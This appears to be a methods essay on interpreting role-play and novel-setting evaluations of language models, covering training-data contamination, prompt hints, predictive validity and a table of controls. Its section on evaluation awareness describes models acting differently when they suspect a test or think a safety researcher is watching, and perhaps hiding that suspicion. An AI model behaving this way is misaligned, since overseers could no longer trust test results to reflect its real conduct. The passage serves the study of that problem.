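Stories in the training data cause a similar problem. A model that plays Kennedy and avoids a war may be repeating what happened in October 1962. A researcher could give it an invented crisis with the same forces, deadlines and options but different countries and a different peaceful way out. If the model still avoids war, it is less likely to be following the historical record. It could instead be following a common story in which leaders step back at the last moment, so the test should include crises where waiting leads to disaster.

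A prompt can also contain unintended hints, such as a line saying that Darwin has never heard of DNA. Researchers can control for this by deleting the hint and asking again, or by asking about something the prompt doesn't list. In discovery tests, they can give the model the same prompt but no way to run experiments, as in AlienCode.

Finally, a model may keep a secret because it never knew it. Asking for the fact without the persona separates ignorance from restraint.

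### When the model suspects a test

A model that decides a scenario is fictional may make choices it wouldn't make if it thought the consequences were real. In the nuclear crises between invented countries, for example, a model might launch a missile because it regards the crisis as a game, or avoid launching one because it thinks a safety researcher is watching.

Models sometimes work out what is going on, as GPT-4o and Qwen3 often did in the social simulations that Wilkens cites. Researchers usually measure this by having an LLM judge read the model's reasoning, but they disagree about what counts as awareness.

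*Value Leakage* (2026) grades evaluation awareness on a scale. A remark that the situation feels strange counts as very weak evidence, while reasoning about why someone would set the test counts as a sign of deeper awareness. A remark that something feels like a simulated scenario also counts as a sign of awareness. *Disentangling Verbalized Evaluation Awareness and Refusal through Neuron-Level Intervention* (2026) separates recognising a hypothetical scenario from recognising a safety test and counts only the latter, so a remark about a simulated scenario could count in the first study but not in the second.

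The narrower definition suits role-play better. If a prompt tells a model that it rules the Klingons and the model says the situation is fictional, that shows only that it has read the prompt. There is more reason for concern if the model says the researchers want to see whether it will attack.

Neither kind of remark shows that the model acted differently. A researcher could test that by presenting the same decision, with the same options and consequences, once as a game and once as an ordinary task with realistic documents. If the choices differ, the presentation affected them. Comparing runs in which the model mentioned a test with runs in which it didn't is a weaker method, because the more extreme scenarios may cause both the suspicion and the unusual choice. The model may also suspect a test without mentioning it.

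### The case for unfamiliar settings

Scores on these tests can be misread in many ways, but recall is much harder to rule out when models are tested on ordinary tasks. Kearns notes that models can get unrealistically high scores by memorising benchmark data, and that changing only the names in arithmetic problems can shift results. In AlienCode, the sharp rise in scores after exploration is strong evidence that the models learned something during the test, which a high score on a well-known programming exam can't show as clearly.

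Success in an unfamiliar setting is stronger evidence about capability than failure, because a model can rarely succeed under invented rules without reasoning. A model that can reason may still fail for many other reasons, including strange words, long prompts and mistaken assumptions about the task. More controls are needed to rule these out before a failure can support a claim about capability.

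Failures can still be useful without those controls. A game developer whose characters repeat secrets needs to fix the game, even if the model could have kept the secrets with a better prompt. A simulated pupil who suddenly understands subtraction needs fixing too. A capability that appears only after a careful reminder doesn't much help users who don't know to give one.

A test's ability to warn of such problems depends on its predictive validity, or how well its results predict later performance. This is probably highest when the test closely resembles the intended use. A test with a game's own prompts and scene records should predict leaks in that game fairly well. The higher error rates in conversations suggest that a single question to a simulated pupil is a poorer guide to a long lesson. Bean and colleagues found that fewer than 10% of benchmarks used complete real-world tasks, and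 only 31.2% of papers compared the benchmark with a more realistic setting.

Researchers could measure predictive validity directly by running a role-play test on several models, putting the same models into a real game, and checking whether those that leaked most in the test also leaked most in the game. They would need enough models to separate any such link from the tendency of stronger models to do better at both.

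### The strongest claim each result supports

| Result | Needed control | Strongest claim it supports |
|---|---|---|
| A character withholds a fact it shouldn't know | The model recalls the fact without the persona, and the character still shares what it may know | The model can withhold facts of this kind under these prompts |
| A character reveals a fact it shouldn't know | A separate question shows that the model understood the boundary | The model doesn't reliably apply the boundary under these prompts |
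| A character states a false belief from its period | The model answers correctly without the persona | The persona changed the answer, and the model has the modern knowledge |
| A model answers badly about a period without a role | Several question formats and a human comparison | The model has gaps in its knowledge of the facts tested |
| An expert persona improves a model's ratings | No persona, and an unrelated persona of equal length | The expert persona improves the rated qualities on these tasks, but not necessarily accuracy |
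| A simulated pupil makes too few mistakes | A detailed profile or a limit on what the model can read | The original prompt doesn't produce a realistic pupil |
| A model solves a renamed planning problem | No sign that it recognised the original | The model can plan from stated rules in problems of this kind and size |
| A model fails a renamed planning problem | The same problem with ordinary names | The new names disrupt the model's planning |
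| A model learns the rules of an invented world | Tests before exploration and with no experiments, then new tasks | The model can discover and use these rules with the tools provided |
| A simulated leader starts a war | Repeated runs with different options, rules and presentation | The model tends to choose war under the conditions tested |
| A model invents a very strange alien | The same prompt without a request for strangeness | The model can describe unusual features, by default or on request |
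| A persona defends an old belief, and a truth probe's score rises | Matched falsehoods and a probe that works on conversations | Training changed the model's answers and its internal representation of the claim |
| A model remarks that it may be in a test | Matched versions that differ only in how realistic they seem | The model suspects a test, and any difference between versions shows that presentation affects its choices |
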